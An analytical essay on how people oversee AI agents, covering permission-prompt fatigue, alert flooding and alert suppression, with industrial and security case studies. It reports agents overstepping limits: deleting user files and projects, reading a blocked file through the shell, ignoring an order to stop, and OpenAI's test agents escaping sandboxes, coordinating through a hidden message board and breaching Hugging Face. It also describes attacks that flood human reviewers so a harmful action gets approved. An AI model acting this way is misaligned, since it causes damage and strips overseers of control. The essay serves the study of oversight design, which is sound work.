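*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares how six widely used harnesses decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. When the agent uses a built-in tool to read or edit a file, the harness can apply a rule based on where the file is. For instance, Claude Code asks before it changes a file in the user's project, while OpenAI's Codex changes it without asking. For shell commands, most harnesses match the command's text against a list of patterns, each of which allows the command, blocks it or sends it to the user.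 Some harnesses also run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, and ask the user when a command fails there and needs to run outside.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) covers 15 products, most of which prompt the user to approve each command or each call to an outside service. A few, such as the coding agent Devin, also prompt the user to approve a whole plan.

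The prompt itself can be hard to read. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a script that combined checking whether the file existed, making the change and searching for the result. The user could answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The `sed -i` command edits a file in place. Codex matches such rules against the start of a command, so this answer would also allow later edits to other files. If the programmer in the earlier example had a similar rule for `rm -rf`, the agent could delete the next folder without a prompt.

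A rule that allows any command starting with `python` is broader than it looks, because it lets the agent run any Python script, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic treats such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing every command.

Users can also turn off nearly all prompts at once, which programmers call "YOLO mode". In Claude Code, this bypass mode still asks for approval before a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, and still obeys any rule that blocks a command. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can do little damage. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, so the figures below describe a form of review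 the company was replacing.

### What the approval rates show

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts by reflex. It reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

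The approval rate is weak evidence for that inference, for the same reason that hospital override rates are. The 3% of requests that users refuse probably include many safe commands, refused because the agent misunderstood the task or chose a clumsy method.

The figure for plans shows that the same users are willing to say no. But a safe plan can still be the wrong way to build something, and rejecting it early saves work later. It may be that 39% of plans need changing and fewer than 3% of commands do.

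The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users who create "don't ask again" rules remove their most routine prompts, so the remaining prompts should be more doubtful and the approval rate should fall. Users may have become less careful between March and August, or the newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand that allows some shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have broad rules, such as one for `python`. Those two figures add up to 48%, which suggests they are shares of all users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent close to full access. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive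 sessions began in bypass mode.

These users no longer see most of the prompts, so they can't refuse them. The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. A safety estimate based on it would leave out the quarter of sessions in which almost nobody was asked anything.

### The test with 1,053 people

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

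The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
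| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows that testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

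Testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This relative drop of about 70% is far larger than the 22% drop that would cancel the benefit of the lower threshold in the earlier example. The automated check's detection rate stayed flat.

### How far to trust the result

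With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure is accurate to within about two percentage points for similar people in a similar session. The larger uncertainty is how well it applies to programmers working on their own projects.

The testers had little reason to be careful. They were working on someone else's code in an environment that existed only for the study, and they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Many programmers would rightly relax in that situation, and Anthropic's documentation recommends bypass mode for isolated environments. A programmer whose server held recent payment records might well have checked more carefully.

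Familiarity with a project also matters, because a newcomer has to work out which folders the agent shouldn't touch. It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands, since Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

Other features of the study probably made the task *easier* than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, at least in Anthropic's judgement. In real work, an agent's mistakes often look like reasonable steps. Anthropic's internal incident log describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

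Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the data can't show whether about one person in seven reads every prompt or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers more carefully could help in the first case but not in the second.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic does not report whether it set the number of prompts before the dangerous one or whether that number depended on how each tester worked. If it depended on the tester, people who clicked quickly would have got through more prompts, and the group with 50 or more would include more careless testers. Detection would then be lower in that group even if nobody got tired. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers it had at each stage, so readers can't judge how precise the 5% is.

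The comparison with the automated check covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so judging the check's 89% also requires knowing how often it raises false alarms, which Anthropic measured in other tests. The company published the study to justify making the check its default, and chose what to test and what to report.

It was more cautious in March, when it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still recommended that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live ones customers depend on). That advice makes sense only if people review such changes far better than the testers did.

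Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

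Outside commentators have mostly accepted the main finding. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but noted that the check still let 11% of the commands through. He asked for independent confirmation of a different claim in the announcement, about attackers who plant instructions in material the agent reads. The tester study also needs independent confirmation.

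### An independent comparison

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest independent experiment, though it tested milder actions on a different group of people, 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

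Participants who had to approve every action refused the 7 unrequested ones 59.6% of the time, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. They approved 94% of the actions the task required, so their refusals were selective. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 approved one of the unrequested actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they welcomed it. The group refused the other six about two-thirds of the time.

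Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 14%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and more than a third were for something the user had not requested. The session was also short, at 18 prompts. However, many people would not mind $12 of travel insurance, so some approvals in Yan's study reflect preference rather than error. Together, the studies suggest that people can review an agent's actions reasonably well in some conditions, but they don't show which condition matters most.

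Yan also tested whether fewer prompts would help. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the required actions by itself and sent the other 10 actions, including all 7 unrequested ones, to the participants. They refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the first group, but groups of 34 and 44 people are too small to draw much from that difference. The test provides little evidence about fatigue, because 18 prompts may not be enough to tire anyone.

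A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand and rules had allowed 15. Most of Yan's participants kept the chance to refuse, which Claude Code users give up when they write broad rules, but approved the actions anyway.

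### Reports of damaged files

Experiments can't show how much damage bad approvals do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from the public issue pages of software projects, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Of the reports, 158 involved confirmed harm. The others described attacks researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses nobody had yet exploited. The team labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

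They judged that the user's part in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. These add up to 111, so at least 6 reports fall into both groups.

In the 80 reports, the prompts never appeared, so users had no chance to catch the dangerous action. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, because these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That is a plausible motive, but people also turn prompts off so that an agent can work while they are away. The motive is clear in one case, where a user of Cursor, another coding tool, switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

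The 31 reports describe a problem that reading the prompts more carefully would not solve. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine because many projects have such a file, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A command to build a program can likewise run code hidden in a library that the program uses. That code could copy the user's login keys, and the prompt would not show it. Even an expert who never got tired would still approve both commands unless they also opened the files involved.

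An agent can misjudge what even a short command it wrote will do. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell interprets `~` as that directory.

These cases show that both problems lead to real losses. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved data that the user could not fully recover. The counts can't show how often people approve harmful actions, because the collection has no record of sessions that went well, including those in which someone refused a bad command. They also can't show whether bypass mode is more dangerous than manual approval, because nobody knows what share of users in each mode had an accident.

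The other 185 reports did not involve user review. In these, the model or the harness failed in ways that the user had little chance to stop. For example, a harness blocked an agent from opening a file, but the agent read it with a shell command instead.

### How programmers say they decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied why people approve agents' requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

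A detection rate of 14% looks very low if nearly half of programmers read prompts carefully. People tend to overrate their own diligence, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject, which may explain part of the gap. But someone can also read a command carefully and still miss the danger in it.

The survey suggests that people examine some requests more closely than others. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. About 82% said they are more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. This is a sensible use of limited attention if people can spot the risky request at a glance. Anthropic's testers were working in the kind of environment where most practitioners say they are more permissive.

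Some interviewees described fatigue or haste. One worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool, and a third approves requests without much thought when a deadline is close. Several others pay less attention because the agent has performed well so far. Someone who saw only the clicks could not tell these reasons apart, and Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

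Refusing a request does not always settle the matter either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

Experienced users may also supervise the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong, rather than approving each action. According to separate Anthropic research described by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

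Supervising an agent by watching for trouble can be a good use of a person's time when mistakes are visible and reversible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects but were still highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. They were judging finished code rather than permission prompts, but a programmer who watches an agent for trouble depends on the same signs.

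Some actions also happen too fast to interrupt. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking her first, and did not stop when she told it to.

### Fatigue, poor information and reasonable trust

Most commands are harmless, so reasonable trust alone can explain the approval rates of 93% and 97%. Trust is a weaker explanation for approving a clearly dangerous command, unless the testers were relying on the study's environment to keep them safe.

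Fatigue is real, but it explains few of the wrong approvals in the tester study. If the testers had kept refusing dangerous commands at their early rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143. The decline during the session therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, or 4%, even if fatigue caused all of it. Among testers who saw the dangerous command early, more than 80% still approved it.

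That calculation covers only fatigue that built up during the session. Testers who already used coding agents may have arrived with a habit of clicking "allow", which a third of the practitioners in the survey might also have. The users' settings also suggest a longer-term effect, since people who tire of the prompts can turn them off permanently.

Rarity probably contributed too, but the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, nearly three times the radiologists' miss rate for rare cancers. Most of the early misses must come from some mixture of established habit, low stakes and not understanding the command. Poor information clearly matters in the reports of damaged files, where some prompts hid the danger completely. It is unknown how many of the testers' misses it explains, because Anthropic does not report whether the testers who approved had read the command or could have explained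 what it would do.

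## Flooding: when escalations outnumber the people who can read them

Each tester in Anthropic's study supervised one agent. An organisation may run dozens, and if each has its own monitor, the alerts add up. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of 20 agents that each raise four alerts an hour. Four an hour is easy to handle, but a person supervising all 20 agents gets 80.

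A flood like this uses up review time, makes reviewers doubt each alert and drives people to mute whole categories of alerts.

### From 4 alerts an hour to 80

When 80 alerts arrive every hour and each takes a minute to read, the reviewer falls 20 alerts further behind every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 160 alerts are waiting, and a reviewer who reads them in order of arrival won't reach the newest for another 2 hours and 40 minutes. The agents either sit idle for that time, if they need approval to continue, or carry on, in which case the reviewer reads about commands that ran hours ago. To keep up, the reviewer would have to spend no more than 45 seconds on each alert and never take a break.

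The effect on belief is less direct. If 2% of one agent's alerts are real, adding 19 similar agents leaves precision at 2%. Precision falls when the extra alerts are less likely to be real than the original ones or repeat them. If a shared password expires and all 20 agents fail to log in, each monitor correctly reports a failure, but the reviewer learns nothing from the last 19 alerts. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

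In Nguyen and colleagues' example, the staff respond to the 80 alerts by muting some of them. Claude Code users do much the same when they click "don't ask again". Muting can do more lasting damage than a backlog, which a reviewer can clear on a quiet night. A muted category stays off until somebody remembers to turn it back on, and reviewers may miss a real problem in the meantime.

In the examples Nguyen and colleagues give, requests grow only in proportion to the number of agents, although they write that systems with many agents generate "exponentially more requests". One workflow with five agents, for instance, produces five approval requests. Growth could be faster if monitors also check what the agents send each other, since 20 agents form 190 possible pairs and 40 agents form 780. Few systems would connect every agent to every other, so actual growth probably falls between these two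 rates.

An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that people can begin reviewing by reflex long before a failure gets through. Until one does, the records show only that people are approving requests on time.

### The Milford Haven refinery

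Industrial plant operators faced this problem decades before the people overseeing AI agents did. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists several other failures. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the screens gave no proper overview of the process. Staff had modified the plant without assessing the consequences and tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut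 it down. The alarms therefore made an existing emergency harder to manage but did not cause it.

A more accurate detector might not have helped much. When one part of a refinery fails, it disturbs pressures, levels and flows elsewhere, so many sensors can correctly detect a problem. The operators needed to know which fault was causing the alarms. A reviewer who gets 20 alerts about one expired password also needs to know the cause, though far less is at stake.

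### AI-written vulnerability reports at curl

The maintainers of curl have published unusually detailed figures on a flood of AI-written reports. curl is free software for transferring data, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and many online services. Its maintainers, led by Daniel Stenberg, rely on outsiders to report security flaws. From 2019, the project paid a reward for each genuine report. By July 2025, it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*).

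At that point, the project was receiving about two reports a week, and only about 5% of those sent in 2025 had turned out to be genuine. About 20% were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". The other three-quarters were neither genuine nor obviously written by AI, though he suspected AI in many of those too.

Two vulnerability reports a week is far fewer than 80 approval prompts an hour, but each report takes much longer to check. A maintainer has to understand the claim, find the code and work out whether an attacker could exploit it. At these rates, the team found one genuine vulnerability about every ten weeks and investigated 19 false reports in between.

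The maintainers first tried to discourage the bad reports. They asked people to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. The maintainers also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Reporters' severity ratings didn't help the maintainers decide what to read first, because every report was "labeled critical". The project ended the rewards at the start of February 2026.

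The bad reports then largely disappeared, but the total number of reports grew. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Within a short period, the project had stopped paying for reports and moved them to a different website and back, and AI tools had improved. The project's figures can't show how much each change contributed.

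By late May, the team was averaging more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). On one Thursday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Stenberg noted in his weekly email, *Daniel's week* (May 18, 2026), that this was two months' worth at the rate of two years earlier.

If April's confirmed share still held in May, the team was receiving about one genuine vulnerability a week, up from one every ten weeks, and about six reports a week that were not vulnerabilities, up from about two. Reports were about three times as likely to be genuine, but the maintainers had more of both kinds to read. Genuine reports also take more work than false ones, because somebody has to fix the flaw and warn users. The maintainers therefore had less reason to doubt each report in 2026 than in 2025, but also less time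 to spend on it.

Some reports that are not vulnerabilities are still useful. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reviews 45 findings from one automated scanner. The team confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 91% pointed to something wrong in the code. Three were not bugs. For the remaining finding, the scanner recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about, so a maintainer who accepted the recommendation without reading it would have made curl less secure.

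Other projects have the same problem. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend. He called the poll unscientific, and people with too many reports may have been more likely to answer.

### A month without reports

In June 2026, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. Customers with paid support contracts could still get help, and the public list of ordinary bugs stayed open. If there was an emergency, he wrote, "we get to read about it in August." According to the weekly email *Daniel's week* (June 20, 2026), a few other projects decided to do the same, including libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint.

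This muted all reports from the public, however serious, because the project stopped reading them. The project also set aside a rule that projects issuing official identifiers for their own vulnerabilities, as curl does, must respond to some critical ones within 72 hours.

*What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the maintainers' delight and immediate relief at the closure, which gave them time to work on neglected code. One report reached Stenberg's private email address, and he ignored it. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the closure, but wrote that he would be surprised if they had.

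At the spring rate, July would have brought about 30 reports, four or five of them genuine. The maintainers expected a surge when they reopened on 3 August, but the first week brought only seven reports, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* (August 8, 2026). That is close to the usual number, so most of July's missing reports did not arrive that week. Some people may have given up or sent their findings later, and others may not have looked for flaws while the project was closed. Stenberg also belongs to security teams that stayed open in July, and they received reports almost as fast as before.

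Stenberg writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project later brought its October release forward after somebody reported a "rather significant flaw". If that report had arrived on 1 July, the closure would have kept the maintainers from reading it for more than a month. The closure may still have been sensible if exhausted volunteers would otherwise have quit, but its safety depended partly on luck.

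The project is now trying a narrower remedy. Stenberg wants people to file flaws of low or medium severity in the public bug tracker from 26 October 2026. This leaves the private queue for serious cases and lets more people help with the rest. However, reporters have to judge the severity before filing, and one who underrates a serious flaw would reveal it to attackers before the maintainers had fixed it.

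### Flooding on purpose

Most of curl's reporters probably wanted money or credit, but an attacker could create the same overload to get a harmful action past the reviewer. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to AI agents from the security organisation OWASP, lists this as "Overwhelming Human in the Loop". It describes attackers who give reviewers too many tasks and false deadlines until the reviewers approve requests in a hurry. The same entry also covers hiding important information from the reviewer and making the system behave inconsistently so that people lose trust in it, neither of which needs a large number of escalations.

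Nguyen and colleagues have similar entries in their catalogue. In one, an attacker waits for a busy period, when reviewers are likely to approve a dangerous request without reading it. Another concerns systems that go ahead with an action if nobody answers in time, so an overloaded reviewer can authorise something dangerous by not responding. They recommend counting an unanswered request as a refusal.

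Both catalogues forecast the deliberate flooding of an AI system's overseers, but neither documents a case. OWASP's catalogue describes real incidents under other headings, such as an attacker slipping a destructive instruction into Amazon's coding agent, but its scenarios for overwhelmed reviewers are hypothetical. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to propose about 1,700 threats, had a certified specialist in AI agents review them, and reduced the list to 193. This method can show that an attack is plausible, but not that anyone has tried it.

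The closest documented precedent is a breach at Uber in September 2022, which didn't involve AI. An attacker who had an Uber contractor's password tried repeatedly to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a prompt to approve the login. The contractor did not approve the first prompts but eventually accepted one. According to Uber, the attacker reached several internal systems and downloaded some staff messages and information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber took some internal tools offline while it responded, and said it had found no sign that the attacker reached the databases that hold sensitive user information.

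Repetition favours the attacker, who needs only one approval. If somebody refuses 99% of unwanted prompts and each decision is independent, the chance of approving at least one in 100 is 63%. Real decisions aren't independent, because a person may tire and make more mistakes, or become suspicious and call the security team after the third prompt.

At Uber, every prompt concerned the same unwanted login, so the repetition was a warning sign. OWASP's scenario is harder to spot because a single dangerous request could be mixed in with many legitimate ones. A defence that works well against repeated prompts may therefore do little against a flood of mostly legitimate requests.

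### Limiting, merging and stopping

One defence is to limit how many escalations each source can send. A login system can stop sending login prompts after a few refusals, though this sometimes locks out a genuine user. Limits failed at curl because a banned reporter could return under a new name. An organisation has more control over its own agents, since it issues their identities and can count what each one does.

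However, a limit that discards the excess alerts could hide the worst cases. If a hijacked agent attempts a dozen dangerous actions in an hour and only the first four alerts reach the reviewer, the other eight actions could go ahead unseen. It is safer to pause the agent when it reaches the limit and keep all its alerts. For the whole queue, Reid and colleagues similarly recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

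The organisation could instead raise the threshold as the queue grows. But an attacker who can influence the queue could then flood it with trivial cases, raising the threshold so that a more serious case passes without review.

Merging related alerts saves time without silencing the agents. The 20 reports of an expired password could become one, with a count and a list of the agents affected. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a more ambitious system at an unnamed company whose cloud service produced 300,000 alerts a day. The software first removes alerts it classes as noise, which leaves about 15,000. It then assesses each minute's remaining alerts together to determine whether an engineer needs to act. It also proposed more than 300 changes to the rules that generate the alerts. Engineers adopted nearly 100 of these changes, which now prevent over 50,000 false alarms a day.

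The decision about whether an engineer needs to act is right 98% of the time. At one decision a minute, about 29 a day would still be wrong. For critical alerts, the noise filter has an F1 score of 0.92, a measure that combines precision with the share of critical alerts the filter keeps. A filter with that score could lose anywhere from none to 15% of critical alerts, so the company can't tell from the score how many serious problems its engineers never see.

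Merging can also hide a real problem when alerts look alike but differ in an important detail. Suppose 20 agents each ask to delete a folder of old logs, and the software combines the requests into one. Nineteen of the folders may be worthless while the twentieth holds the only record of last week's payments. A reviewer who checks one example and approves the group would probably miss the payment record. The software should merge alerts only if they have the same cause and possible consequences, and it should let the reviewer open each one.

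An organisation can also treat a surge of alerts as an incident, and stop the agents behind it while someone investigates the cause. At Milford Haven, staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A rule that stops the agents once the queue passes a set length would take that decision away from people who are already overloaded. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking warning signs such as the age of the queue, the number of approvals an hour and the time spent on each case. They also want reviewers to have the authority to stop agents and undo their actions.

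Such a rule lets an attacker halt useful work by setting off enough alerts. Pausing only the agents behind the surge limits the disruption, but someone still has to watch the rest of the queue. If the whole team is investigating 500 strange login failures, the one alert about an agent copying the customer database may go unopened.

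## Suppression: how a real problem fails to reach anyone who can act

A reviewer who never receives an alert usually has no reason to look for it, whereas one with too many alerts can at least see the backlog. Suppression can happen before anything detects the problem, on the way to the reviewer, or after the reviewer has read the warning.

Flooding often leads to suppression, because people who get too many alerts switch some of them off. Eleven workers died when the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. The rig's gas and fire sensors could sound a general alarm automatically. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, told a federal inquiry that July that this function had been "inhibited" for about a year, because managers didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. The sensors still sent warnings to the control room,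 but someone there had to sound the general alarm by hand.

Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice. The setting had the benefit of letting a person check a reading before waking 126 people. But in an emergency, the crew's warning depended on someone in the control room noticing the danger and acting in time.

A coding agent's "don't ask again" rule silences a whole category of prompts. An AI filter can do the same to alerts without anyone choosing to mute them.

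### The alarm that failed before the 2003 blackout

People who mute an alarm know they have done so, at least at first, but on 14 August 2003 the operators of an electricity grid in Ohio lost their alarms without realizing it. By that evening, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility that supplied the area around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's control room had software that sounded an alarm when grid equipment failed. The software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m., and nothing on the operators' screens showed this. Over the next hour and a half, three major transmission lines failed after touching overgrown trees, and the operators received no alarm for any of them.

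Other people had information that could have exposed the fault. An operator at a neighbouring utility phoned at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly cut out, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it. When the computer running the alarm software crashed at 2:41 p.m., an automatic page went to FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted it and thought that had solved the problem, but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

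The operators realised that something was seriously wrong with their system at about 3:42 p.m. Shortly after 4 p.m., another line failed and the blackout began to spread from state to state. The task force calculated that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed might have prevented the spread. The broken alarm was one of several causes. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to the lines, and the regional organisation overseeing the grid was having trouble with its own monitoring software.

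### Target's unanswered alerts

Target's detection tool worked in 2013 and its alerts reached the security team, so the failure came at a later stage. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a US Senate Commerce Committee staff report based partly on press reports, describes urgent alerts on 30 November and 2 December, when the attackers installed malware to send the stolen data out of the network. The data began to leave on 2 December, so the first alert came early enough to prevent the theft. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Justice Department contacted it. By then, the thieves had details of about 40 million payment cards.

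Target gave a slightly different version in March 2014, saying that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. If so, somebody read the warning and misjudged it, which is a different problem from an alert that nobody opened. Neither version shows whether alert fatigue was to blame. That would depend on how many similar alerts the team had been getting and how many were false.

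### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and left each other notes on an improvised message board. Some attacked Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass the test.

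OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe several warnings that staff saw beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
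| 5 July | After agents overloaded a shared internal service, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator access | Staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert that led to a response | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

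The gap from 8 to 13 July arose mainly because OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests. The company already had monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works, for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents used by its staff. OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that blocks hacking, but a weaker reason to go without a monitor that only reports, since such a monitor need not affect how well the model does.

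The failure on 5 July was one of communication. Two groups of staff had already seen the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident didn't know it existed or understand why it mattered. They had found an intruder in one service, and rebuilding that service was a sensible response to what they knew. If they had known that agents in separate tests were working together, they would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests off. OpenAI has not explained what the May team did with its observation, and says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

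The 27 June incident is harder to explain, because the detector worked and the responders found the cause. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. The staff may have mistaken a real warning for a false alarm, since a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity.

OpenAI accepts in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it uses "could", which concedes less. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That is a fair description of the 27 June alert, but whether it is fair for the May sighting depends on whether the team told anybody.

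### Whether a faster alarm would have helped

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to tests like these. It says the new system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This may well be true, but it is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the event. The company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so they would be expected to do well on that same incident. OpenAI also hasn't published how many false alarms the new system raises. If the page had arrived among 80 others that day, a day's notice might not have helped much. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the agents were still allowed to carry on.

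As a second change, OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Previously, a test kept running if responders were unsure whether the alert was real.

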